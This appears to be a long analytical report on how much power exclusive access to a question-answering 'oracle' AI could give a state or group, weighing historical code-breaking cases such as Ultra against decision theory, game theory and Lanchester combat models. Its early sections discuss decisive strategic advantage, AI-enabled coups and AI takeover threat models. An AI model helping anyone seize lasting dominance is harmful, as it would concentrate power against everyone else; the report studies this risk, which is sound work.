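# How much power superior advice has given its holders, and what that implies for exclusive access to a question-answering AI

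## Question-answering AI and what counts as decisive power

A question-answering AI gives answers and advice but takes no action itself. Suppose one became more accurate than any human expert on every subject, and only one head of government could use it. The leader could ask where a rival's submarines are, whether a neighbouring government will last the winter, how to split a hostile coalition, or how to build a better missile interceptor. Every answer would be better than what the ministries would have produced, but the leader would still have the same army, budget and officials as before. It is an open question how much more power the leader would have.

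Weaker versions of this situation have occurred many times. Governments have read their enemies' ciphers for years, and traders have had news before the market did. This report calls the person, group or state with the better source of answers its *holder*. What past holders achieved with their sources is evidence about what the holder of an AI adviser could do.

### Where the idea comes from

Writers on AI safety usually call a question-answering AI an *oracle*. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the mailing-list message *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) suggested that designers would find it easier to specify the goal of answering questions than the goal of remaking the world well. His sample instruction was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using certain circuits and information sources,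 and to print it on ten pages. People could then ask what would happen if they did various things, or ask for drugs to cure cancer, before anyone launched an AI that acts on its own.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and cautiously concludes that it would probably be safer than an AI that can act freely. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with a genie, which carries out one command and waits for the next, and a sovereign, which pursues long-range goals by itself. According to Grace's summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), each type can more or less do the work of the others, since the owner of an oracle can ask for a blueprint and have people build it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues,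 2025) proposes a recent design for a question-answering AI, called a "Scientist AI", which has no goals of its own. It generates causal theories to explain data and uses them to compute how probable different answers are.

Most of this work is about whether the machine would be safe to run. In the exchange that prompted Bostrom's message, Michael Wilson worried that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan lets it reshape the world through them. Bostrom's reply briefly raised a different worry, that whoever could ask the questions would be "in a very powerful position". That would hold even if the AI worked perfectly. Bostrom gave no argument for it in the message, though, and how powerful the position would be depends a good deal on what the holder asks for.

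### Four kinds of answer

The leader's four questions were of different kinds. The position of a submarine is a hidden fact, which somebody already knows and is keeping secret. The fate of a government has to be forecast, because nobody knows it yet. Splitting a coalition requires a plan, and the interceptor is an invention, a design for something that does not exist. LessWrong's entry reports a similar division into question-answerers, predictors and advisors, which Luke Muehlhauser published from a draft by Daniel Dewey. Inventions need a separate category, which that division lacks, because arguments that AI could bring overwhelming power rely heavily on them.

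Historical intelligence mostly supplied hidden facts. Someone reading a deciphered enemy order that gives a time and a place needs no special brilliance to profit from it. An AI may instead reason superbly, but it cannot look up what no sensor or informant has reported. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner 2026), a sceptical essay by a former head of US counterintelligence policy, uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. The United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had placed no offensive missiles there, since the Soviets had never done anything like it before. Brenner thinks a system that learns only from historical data would tend to make the same mistake. A good enough forecaster might well have told the president that missiles were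 likely, but it could not have shown him the launch sites.

So the historical record is most directly relevant to hidden facts. It is also some guide to forecasts and plans, because rulers have always had advisers of very unequal quality. It is least useful for inventions, where the nearest precedents are secret weapons programmes, which required more than knowing the design. A state that understood the physics of the atomic bomb still could not build one without plants to enrich uranium or make plutonium.

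### Exclusive access and decisive strategic advantage

Exclusive access means that only the holder can use the source, or that the holder has a much better version of it than anyone else. With AI the second case is more realistic, since rivals will usually have some system of their own. Mild forms already exist. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that developers give approved parties first access to some of their most advanced models.

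The same paper uses a toy game to isolate the value of exclusive advice. A treasure lies in one of two places, with equal probability, and two players each choose one place to search. If only one picks correctly, that player gets the whole treasure, worth 1. Otherwise they split it. With no advice, each gets 1/2 on average. If one player learns where the treasure is, half the time the other guesses right and they split it, and half the time the informed player takes everything, so the informed player averages (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1) = 3/4. If both players learn where it is, each gets 1/2 again, so the informed player's gain of 1/4 depended entirely on the other player not knowing.

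Many answers, such as a cure for cancer, are valuable even if everyone has them. But power over rivals is relative, so it depends heavily on who else has access. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) points out that copies of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still give nobody a strategic lead, if different parties controlled the copies. The number of people who share access also matters, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers groups as small as a single person.

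The most extreme outcome is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve lasting dominance over all rivals. Bostrom's book sets the threshold at complete world domination. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds duration, since the holder must be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power indefinitely. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. For example, several states can do catastrophic damage to their rivals with nuclear weapons, but none of them rules the world. To dominate a nuclear power, a holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which, as Patell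 and Guest stress, requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

Researchers disagree about whether AI could give anyone such a lead. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows, and then to produce weapons that could disable a rival's defences cheaply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says a state with that kind of lead could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy. AI does not have to act by itself to shift power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists prediction and automated decision support among the things that may extend the influence of whoever controls them. Doubters reply that new technologies normally spread before a small group can exploit them.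 Paul Christiano, in a guest section of Grace's post, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Brenner doubts the power of knowledge itself, because the future is not fixed, data on hard targets is missing, and leaders with closed minds will not listen.

The two camps are partly arguing about different kinds of AI. The dominance argument relies on AI doing research and running weapons on a vast scale, whereas Brenner discusses a forecaster that informs a human decision. An AI that only gives advice falls between the two. It could give its holder the design for a weapon or a better AI, but people would have to build it, and they would need money, factories, time and a reason to cooperate.

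### A scale of effect

"Powerful" can mean anything from able to win a skirmish to able to rule the world, and writers on secret intelligence readily shift between these meanings. Dividing power into five grades keeps the claims distinct.

| Grade | Effect of the superior source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No visible effect | In 1973 Israel had ample evidence that Egypt meant to cross the Suez Canal, and its military intelligence chief dismissed the idea |
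| 1 | Decided an engagement | In 1942 American code-breakers learned of the Japanese plan to attack Midway, and US carriers lay in wait |
| 2 | Changed the length or cost of a contest | Ultra, the Allied intelligence from decrypted high-grade enemy ciphers, is the standard candidate for shortening the Second World War |
| 3 | Changed who won | Polish code-breakers read Soviet military ciphers in 1920, and some historians think this saved Warsaw and the war |
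| 4 | Gave lasting dominance | No clear case from intelligence; the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru come nearest, and they rested on much besides knowledge |

The examples only illustrate the grades, and historians could argue over most of them. Each grade compares what happened with a *counterfactual*, a reasoned account of what would have happened had one factor been absent. Grades do not necessarily add up, since foreknowledge can win a side a dozen engagements without changing who wins the war.

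The Spanish case is one of the few candidates for the top grade. In the comments under Grace's post, Joshua Fox offered it as a small-scale example of a decisive strategic advantage, arguing that a few hundred men conquered a large empire and that this happened at least twice, so it was not just luck. Others answered that European diseases did much of the killing, and that the Spaniards had far more than a few hundred men once local rebels joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the second objection missed the point, because an AI would also have human allies and might win by advising one faction in a war among humans. That is a fair reply about how a takeover could look, but the case is weak evidence about advice. The Spaniards also had steel, horses and immunity to the diseases they brought, and nobody can say how much of the result came from better judgement.

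### What stands between an answer and power

Brenner's examples point to the most obvious limit, *uptake*, which is the degree to which a decision-maker receives advice, believes it and acts on it in time. The Israeli intelligence chief had the evidence but was certain it could not mean what it seemed to mean. In 1941 high-ranking American officers refused to run a wargame of an attack on Pearl Harbor because they found the scenario too improbable. It is not obvious that a more accurate source would have persuaded the chief or the officers. An AI might earn more trust than a junior analyst does, but it would first have to build a long record of being right.

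Acting on a secret may also reveal it. If convoy after convoy steers around the waiting submarines, the enemy will start to suspect that its ciphers have been broken. Holders therefore leave some good answers unused and invent cover stories for others. This may be less of a limit for an AI, because a rival cannot disable it by changing a codebook, though it could try to steal or sabotage it. Patell and Guest also warn that states that feared for their survival might start a preventive war.

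Opponents can also adapt. Brenner remarks that carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain, but governments do react to one another's moves. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game in which an honest, private and fully informed adviser leaves its user worse off. A defender can guess at a hidden fact or decline to guess. Without the AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines, the attacker picks the move that suits a cautious opponent, and the defender scores 3. If the defender has an AI that knows the fact, and the attacker knows that the AI exists, the attacker expects a correct guess and switches moves, and the defender scores only 2. Under the same payoffs, the defender would score 4 if the attacker did not know about the AI, because the attacker would not switch. The example depends on the two sides' interests not being exactly opposed, but it shows that an adviser's value can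 depend on whether anyone else knows about it.

### What historical cases can show

Sources that were exclusive, long-lived and important are rare. Many of the well-documented ones come from the two world wars. Those from the Second World War often involve the same alliance, the same enemies and sometimes the same code-breakers, so ten such cases provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

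The sample also favors successes. Books and films cover broken ciphers that led to victories much more than those that yielded only useless telegrams, which archives may not have kept. Governments also distort the record by releasing documents late. Britain kept Ultra secret until the 1970s, so for almost thirty years historians explained Allied campaigns without it. Some successes presumably remain secret today, which biases the sample in the other direction.

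Fox also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by using its first few atomic bombs on Soviet cities and then building more. A commenter called Lumifer replied that alternate history is not falsifiable, and that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a huge territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Lumifer's version seems more plausible, but historical records can't settle the question. Claims about how a war would have gone without code-breakers are also untestable. States with great code-breaking services tended to be rich and well armed too, so it is hard to separate the effect of their intelligence from that of their wealth and weapons.

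The historical cases can show how an answer led to a result and where along the way the advantage was lost. They can also count against the claim that knowing more brings dominance by itself, if a state read its rivals' secrets for decades and the balance of power barely moved. They cannot set an upper limit on the power AI could give, because no past holder had a source that answered questions on every subject. For example, the Allied code-breakers who could report where a U-boat had orders to go could not also be asked to design a better torpedo.

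## What theory says better answers are worth

Historical cases are too few, and their causes too hard to separate, to show how much power a given amount of knowledge brings. We can calculate this for simple situations using decision theory and game theory. These theories also help explain why the same answer can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to another, and why in some contests it harms the person who has it.

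### A lone decision-maker

The *value of information* is how much better a decision-maker expects to do with a piece of information than without it. Suppose a convoy can take a northern or a southern road. An ambush is equally likely to be on either one, and running into it would mean a loss of 100. A commander who knows nothing more expects to lose 50 on either road. An adviser who names the safe road 90% of the time cuts the expected loss to 10, so the advice is worth 40. Perfect advice would be worth 50, which is the maximum because it removes the entire expected loss.

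The value of advice also depends on how often the commander follows it and what options are available. If the commander follows the advice half the time and otherwise picks a road at random, the expected loss is half of 10 plus half of 50, or 30, and the value of the advice falls to 20. If the enemy has men on both roads, the commander loses 100 either way and even perfect advice is worth nothing. Now suppose there is a third road, through the mountains, that is always safe but means losing 20 in fuel and delay. Without advice the commander takes that road and loses 20, so the 90% adviser saves only 10. A new option can therefore lower the value of an answer as well as raise it, and a state with plenty of safe fallbacks may gain less from an answer than a state with none.

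In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell called source A more informative than source B if, in any decision problem, every expected loss attainable with B is also attainable with A. He proved that this is true whenever adding noise to A reproduces B. For example, an adviser who is right 90% of the time can imitate one who is right 70% of the time by reversing the answer at random one time in four (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7), so nobody has a reason to prefer the 70% adviser, whatever the decision. Blackwell also proved the converse for problems with two possible states of the world. Other statisticians soon extended the converse to any experiment with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction too in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

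It follows that having information is never worse than having none, since a decision-maker can always ignore it. But the theorem does not rank every pair of sources. An AI that answers most questions better than a spy does may still give a worse answer to the one question a decision depends on.

According to Eichberger and Pasichnichenko's *Value of Partial Information* (2025), the result also requires the decision-maker to maximise expected utility and to know exactly how reliable the source is. Someone who knows the reliability only roughly, and dislikes that uncertainty, may prefer to have no information. The paper cites an experiment in which most subjects averse to such uncertainty put a negative value on information. The owner of a new AI would be in much the same position, at least until the AI had answered many questions whose answers people could check.

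According to *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), people who give information too little weight never do worse than they would with none, while people who give it too much can lose heavily. If scouts have already made the commander 95% sure that the ambush is in the north, ignoring the 90% adviser and going south loses 5 on average. Ignoring the scouts and always following the adviser loses 10. Even when the adviser puts the ambush in the south, the odds are still about two to one that it is in the north, because the scouts' evidence was stronger.

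### Contests

Blackwell's theorem concerns decisions in which nobody else reacts. In a contest, as in Mattsson and colleagues' game, the opponent may act differently because the holder has the information.

*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) shows that in a broad class of games where one side's gain is the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it. The reason is similar to Blackwell's. The player can ignore the new information and still guarantee the same average result as before, even if the opponent knows all about it. In matching pennies, one such game, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins a dollar from the other if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. Two competent players break even on average, but a player who can foresee the other's choice wins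 a dollar every round.

Few conflicts between states are like this, since both sides usually want to avoid a ruinous war. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a card game, due to Bassan and colleagues, in which knowledge makes both players poorer. A card is red or black with equal probability. One player guesses the colour aloud, then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, they get $2 each. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player does best to contradict the first, and each averages $3. When both know it, both name the true colour and get $2. If only the first player knows the colour and the second is aware of this, the first names the true colour, the second copies the guess, and both again get $2.

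Information can also hurt the side that gets it and help the other. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) discusses two manufacturers of the same good. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that production is free and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose one firm sees the other's output before choosing its own. The firm that goes first knows this and makes 6 units. The follower's best response is to make 3, so the price is 3, the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. The follower would do better if the leader expected it to ignore what it saw and make 4 units anyway. But once the leader has made 6, making 4 would earn the follower only 8, so the leader has no reason to expect that.

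### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams studied the extreme case of this problem, in which one player, the predictor, has perfect foresight. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. Each most wants to drive on while the other swerves, and least wants a crash. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the predictor's rank first.

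| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Predictor drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the opponent knows that the predictor will correctly foresee the opponent's choice. If the opponent chooses to swerve, the predictor will drive on, and the opponent gets 2. If the opponent chooses to drive on, the predictor will swerve to avoid the crash, and the opponent gets 4. So the opponent drives on, and the predictor gets 2. Brams calls this the *paradox of omniscience*.

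Foresight would have helped if it had been secret. The ranks show only an order of preference, but if they are treated as payoffs, two ordinary drivers in a standard equilibrium each swerve half the time and average 2.5. A secret predictor facing such an opponent gets 4 half the time and 2 the other half, averaging 3. A predictor whose ability is public gets 2.

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams (1983) counts six games with this problem among the 78 structurally different games in which two players have two options each and strictly rank the four outcomes. In two more, public foresight leaves the predictor with a lower-ranked outcome than the opponent gets, and both miss an outcome they would have preferred. The eight games include Chicken, which analysts often use as a model of nuclear crises, the contests where a head of government would most want good advice.

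Brams tried to escape the paradox by changing the rules. In his *theory of moves*, players start from some outcome and take turns changing their choices, thinking several steps ahead. Suppose both drivers in Chicken are about to swerve, and the predictor considers driving on to get 4 instead of 3. The opponent, left with 2, can threaten to drive on as well. Both would then face a crash, and the predictor would have to swerve and settle for 2 while the opponent got 4. A predictor who foresees this is content with 3, and so is the opponent, who faces the same reasoning. This makes sense for a slow crisis in which ships can turn round, but it is less convincing for a missile launch, which nobody can take back. Brams also identified six games vulnerable to a second paradox, which the theory of moves may not resolve.

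The predictor can also escape this outcome by committing first. A driver who tears off the steering wheel in full view of the other can no longer swerve, so the other has to. A predictor who does this before the opponent chooses gets 4. A driver without foresight could do the same, so the gain comes from committing first and being seen to do it, not from foresight.

A predictor might also hide its ability. In *Superior Beings*, a book about contests between people and an all-knowing being, Brams (2007) observes that in certain games it is rational for the superior player to obscure its choices by acting arbitrarily. Hiding the ability would be difficult for a government if everyone knew it had the question-answering AI.

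But hiding the ability is not always wise. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) find eight games in which public foresight leads to an outcome that both players rank first or second and could not otherwise sustain. They think the Cuban missile crisis was one of these games rather than Chicken. In their version, the United States would rather bomb the missiles than leave them in Cuba, but prefers a compromise if the Soviets are withdrawing. The Soviets expect the Americans to foresee their choice, so they withdraw the missiles to avoid an air strike, their worst outcome. In Chicken, by contrast, the predictor would give way to defiance, and the opponent takes advantage of that.

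The foresight does not need to be perfect. Brams and Kilgour also model Iran choosing whether to develop nuclear weapons while Israel, which has good intelligence, decides whether to attack. They rank Iran's outcomes as 4 (best) for developing weapons without being attacked, 3 for refraining and not being attacked, 2 for developing weapons and being attacked, and 1 (worst) for refraining and being attacked anyway. If Israel predicts Iran's choice correctly with probability p and acts on the prediction, Iran averages 3p + 1(1 − p) by refraining and 2p + 4(1 − p) by developing weapons, so refraining is better once p exceeds 3/4. Brams and Kilgour suggest that this helps explain the 2015 nuclear agreement. The evidence is thin, since they chose the rankings knowing how both crises had turned out, and they concede that nobody can verify the rankings in the Chicken version of the Cuban crisis.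 The agreement also did not last, and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

In *Game theory and omniscience*, the philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023) rejects Brams's solution, arguing that the paradox has no resolution in normal games and that omniscience is an asset in some games and a liability in others. That seems right, since the theory of moves, commitment and secrecy all help by turning Chicken into a different game, though in practice states can often do that. A government would still need to know which game it was in before deciding whether to advertise its adviser or deny having one, and it could hardly do both at once with different rivals.

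### Random choice as a defence

A predictor can win every round of matching pennies only if the opponent's choices are predictable. An opponent who tosses a fair coin at the last moment and shows whichever side comes up will win half the rounds on average, even if the predictor knows everything about the opponent's character, habits and plans. More generally, in any game of pure conflict with a finite number of options, each side can choose among its options at random, using probabilities that guarantee at least a certain average result. The guarantee holds even if the other side knows those probabilities, as long as it cannot foresee the individual draw.

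The targets need not be equally valuable. Suppose a raider can attack a port, where success is worth 90, or a village, where it is worth 10, and the defender can guard only one. The raider's safest strategy is to attack the port at random one time in ten. This earns 9 on average whether the defender guards the port (0.9 × 10) or the village (0.1 × 90), so even a brilliant forecaster cannot help the defender push the average lower. An ordinary defender can also hold the raider to 9 by guarding the port at random nine times in ten, so the forecaster adds nothing against a raider who randomises properly.

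Randomness protects a choice only until someone starts to carry it out. Once the enemy has tossed a coin and sent men to the northern road, a drone can photograph the ambush. Large operations are especially easy to detect because armies have to move fuel and ammunition weeks ahead. Randomness also stops helping when only one option is left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* discusses a teacher who picks the day of a surprise test at random. If the last possible day comes up, the students will know the evening before. Real opponents are worse at randomizing than the theory supposes, because people are poor at making up random sequences and a general may be unwilling to choose at random where soldiers will die.

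### Knowledge against numbers

To compare knowledge with armies, it helps to have a model in which both appear. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known one during the First World War. Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, was interested mainly in air combat. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a modern derivation. Let R red units fight G green units, and let each red unit destroy r green units per hour while each green unit destroys g red ones. Red then loses gG units per hour and Green loses rR. It follows that the quantity

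rR² − gG²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts out positive, Green reaches zero first and Red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the *square* of its numbers, which is why the result is called the square law.

Numbers matter so much because a larger side fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In MacKay's example, Red has twice as many units as Green and wins even though each Green unit is three times as effective. Green's units would have to be four times as effective for the two sides to destroy each other, and more effective than that for Green to win. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) gives the general rule that stopping an army n times larger takes more than n² times the firepower per unit, so a side outnumbered ten to one would need more than a hundred times the firepower per unit.

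Better intelligence can make units more effective, for instance by showing them where the enemy is so that they waste fewer shots. Schreiber (1964), in *Note on the Combat Value of Intelligence and Command Control Systems*, included the efficiency of intelligence and command in equations like Lanchester's and found that improving it could have the same effect as a substantial increase in numbers. Still, advice is unlikely to make every unit four times as deadly.

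Knowledge may be worth more when it lets a commander choose which forces meet. In MacKay's example, Green has 100 units, each three times as effective as one of Red's 200. Green would lose a single battle against all 200, but if it catches them in two separate halves, it has about 82 units left after the first fight and 58 after the second, and wins the war. By the same arithmetic, Green could win with no advantage in effectiveness if it caught the 200 in five groups of 40. It would finish with about 45 units (100² − 5 × 40² = 2,000, whose square root is about 45). To do that, Green would have to find each group alone and destroy it before the next arrived, which takes excellent intelligence and enough speed to use it.

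Knowing where the enemy is can even change which law applies. When gunners fire blindly into an area, they score more hits if it holds more enemy units, so a larger force no longer benefits from spreading the fire over more targets. Strength then grows in proportion to numbers, and a side with half as many units needs them to be only twice as effective to match its opponent. MacKay concludes that tanks should hide and disperse, so that they can aim while the enemy has to guess. *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* applies a variant of the equations to show that attacking guerrillas can use tactics to defeat regular troops who have more men and weapons overall.

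All this depends on strong assumptions. The square law applies when the forces are fully exposed to each other and every unit can target the enemy, as *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) points out. It also assumes that neither side receives reinforcements and that chance plays no part. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) uses chance to explain the gap between the model's results and the recorded course of particular battles.

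Lanchester's square law fits data from ground combat poorly. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on historical battles, none of which could establish the law, and says Lanchester did not think it should apply to ground combat. Pincombe and Pincombe (2016) fitted Lanchester-type models to six battles of the Falklands War and explained at most 10% of the variation, though six battles is a very small sample. MacKay finds the poor fit unsurprising because well-recorded battles tend to be series of small engagements rather than one general engagement.

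The fourfold figure follows from the assumptions and is not a measured exchange rate between knowledge and soldiers. Its failure may even favor a side with better information. *How Important are Superior Numbers?* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) found that losses in American Civil War battles depended more on how many troops each side effectively engaged than on the total size of the armies. A commander who knows where the enemy is should be better at getting units into action.

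### What nobody can predict

The examples so far simply stipulate how accurate the adviser is. In reality some questions limit the accuracy of any adviser, however intelligent.

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by two days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. The weather behaves somewhat like this. A better forecaster can get more out of the existing measurements, but a leader who asks about the weather on a particular morning three months away will get little more than the seasonal average. Nobody knows how far wars and revolutions are chaotic in this strict sense, though small accidents have clearly mattered in both.

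Other facts have gone unrecorded, like the missile sites in Cuba while no U-2s were flying. A very capable AI would probably find traces that people miss, such as a village shop selling out of batteries, so fewer facts may be out of reach than human analysts suppose. But the AI could find that trace only if someone had recorded the shop's sales.

Choices that nobody has made yet are the hardest to predict, because the prediction can affect them. A commander who is told which road the convoy will take can send it down the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weatherman who warns that a midnight tsunami will cause deaths along the shore. Because of the warning, sightseers come to watch the wave and some of them drown, so the forecast comes true. Likewise, whether a rival will attack next month may depend on what the leader does after asking. The adviser can give conditional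 forecasts, one in case the leader reinforces the border and one in case the leader offers talks. But only one of those things will happen, so nobody will find out whether the other forecast was right. Forecasting contests can show how often an AI is right about events that it does not influence, but a leader choosing between policies has to trust its forecasts about the ones that are never tried.

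## Ultra: what reading enemy ciphers did for the Allies

From 1941 until the end of the Second World War, Britain and its allies read a large share of the German and Italian armed forces' most secret radio messages. The resulting intelligence, called Ultra, is probably the best-documented case of a large information advantage. Since the records began to open in the 1970s, historians have been able to check what each message contained, when it reached a commander, what else the commander knew and what orders followed.

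The most influential account comes from Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, and later wrote the official history of British intelligence in the war. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), Hinsley says that historians can learn fairly accurately from the archives what decrypted messages did for a particular operation, but need a counterfactual to judge what the operation did for the course of the war. He admits that this is dubious, but sees no other way to judge Ultra's importance.

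### What the Allies could read, and how soon

The Germans enciphered most of their military radio traffic on Enigma, a machine whose settings they changed every day. Each service and region had its own settings, known as a key, so solving the air force's key for the day did not let a code-breaker read the navy's messages. The Germans at one time used about fifty Enigma keys at once, according to *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, a talk given at Cambridge (Hinsley, 1993). Code-breakers at Bletchley Park often solved the most important keys by breakfast, and could then read the rest of that day's messages as soon as their listening stations picked them up.

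The Germans increasingly used a more complex teleprinter cipher, which the British nicknamed Fish, for messages between Berlin and its senior commanders. Even with Colossus, an early electronic computer, Bletchley read these messages five to seven days late. The delay mattered less than it would have with Enigma, because the Fish messages were mostly about long-term plans. Bletchley's staff had to grow from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 in early 1944 to do all this work, and at the peak they produced 90,000 Enigma and Fish decrypts a month.

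| Cipher | Read from | Delays and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| German air force Enigma | Spring 1940 | Little practical use before 1941 |
| German naval Enigma (U-boats) | June 1941 | Little delay at first; unreadable from February to December 1942; usually hours or days after that |
| Italian machine cipher for shipping | End of June 1941 | Little delay |
| German army Enigma in North Africa | September 1941 | Lost in December 1941; at least a week late in May 1942; about 24 hours from June 1942 |
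| Fish | Regularly from May 1943 | Five to seven days |

For the first year the decrypts did the British very little good. During the campaigns in Norway and France in 1940, the British had plenty of German air force messages but lacked the secure procedures and expertise to use them. Deutsch, a historian who had served in American wartime intelligence, points to a simpler problem in his 1978 essay *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*. In Norway, and again in Greece in 1941, British commanders had a daily account of the enemy's units but far too few troops to act on it. Hinsley does credit the decrypts with helping the British retreat from Greece in good order.

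The two historians disagree about whether Ultra helped to win the Battle of Britain. Hinsley finds no substance in the claim, while Deutsch thinks Ultra was essential, partly because an intercept of 5 June 1940 led British scientists to the radio beams that guided German bombers. John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, says in the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* that Germany had the advantage in code-breaking early in the war because British communications were so insecure.

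### The Atlantic

Britain depended on supplies shipped across the Atlantic, and German submarines, or U-boats, tried to cut them off. Admiral Karl Dönitz gathered the U-boats into packs to attack merchant convoys, which required a constant stream of radio orders and position reports. Once Bletchley could read these messages, the Admiralty could send convoys around the packs.

In the four months to the end of June 1941, U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month. From July to December they averaged 120,000 tons, and in November they sank only 62,000. Hinsley cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. The drop in the monthly average accounts for just under a million tons of that over six months. The rest is an allowance for the growing number of U-boats, which would have sunk more if they had found more convoys. The estimate is rough, and in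 the 1993 talk Hinsley gave the same 1.5 million tons for the last four months of the year alone, which would mean that without Ultra, U-boats would have sunk nearly 500,000 tons a month.

Rerouting did not cause the whole fall in losses. In the same months, Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean, and in September the US Navy began escorting convoys. Hinsley counts the transfer as another result of Ultra, because British attacks on Mediterranean shipping had prompted it. In *Enigma*, the economist Oehlen (2025) plots monthly losses for the whole war and sees little change around the first break into the U-boat cipher, perhaps because the Allies were still learning to use it. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the drop in tonnage, and it makes the figure of 350 ships seem less reliable.

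Convoy SC 48, which sailed from Nova Scotia for Liverpool that October, illustrates how rerouting worked. Oehlen takes the account from the German naval historian Jürgen Rohwer. On the morning of 12 October Bletchley was reading messages from two days earlier, and at 10:40 it reported four U-boats threatening the convoy. Half an hour later London advised Washington to move the convoy, and by 13:15 the convoy had a new course. Three days later another U-boat, U-553, met the convoy by chance, and three ships were lost. Bletchley decrypted the orders to U-553 and the boats around it 26 hours too late.

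The Germans changed the U-boat cipher in February 1942, and Bletchley could not read the new one until December. It then read the cipher so well that U-boats found only one convoy on the main routes in the first two weeks of January 1943. But by March there were so many U-boats that knowing their positions no longer gave convoys a safe route. Losses again came close to a level that would have disrupted Britain's supplies if it had continued.

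The Allies then went on the attack with stronger escorts, small aircraft carriers, better radar, and at last enough long-range aircraft to cover the middle of the ocean. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*, a once top-secret US Navy study from 1952, shows how fast the battle over the North Atlantic convoys turned.

| 1943 | Ships sunk | U-boats sunk | Ships sunk per U-boat lost |
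|---|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 | 3.6 |
| March | 48 | 6 | 8.0 |
| April | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| May | 19 | 34 | 0.56 |

Surface ships sank 27 of these 60 U-boats, land-based aircraft 30 and carrier aircraft three. Dönitz withdrew from the North Atlantic in May. Hinsley thinks Ultra made the victory complete, because the Allies used it to direct the new forces, but he gives it sole credit only for the earlier success of rerouting convoys.

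W. J. R. Gardner's book *Decoding History* (1999) gives Ultra a smaller part in the Atlantic campaign. According to Law's summary in *Derek Law's Bibliography*, Gardner considers Ultra useful, very occasionally crucial, and only one part of a complicated campaign. Bell (2001) adds, in a review also titled *Decoding History*, that historians who rushed to write Ultra into the story after 1974 often exaggerated its importance.

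### Measuring the effect on convoys

The Operations Evaluation Group could not settle the matter with statistics. Its analysts looked at 34 U-boat packs that patrolled the North Atlantic between March 1943 and March 1944, counting a pack again if it moved to a new position. In 20 cases decrypts gave timely warning of the pack, and it found a convoy in 16 (80%). In 17 cases the decrypts came too late or not at all, and the pack found a convoy in 15 (88%). The difference is not meaningful with so few cases.

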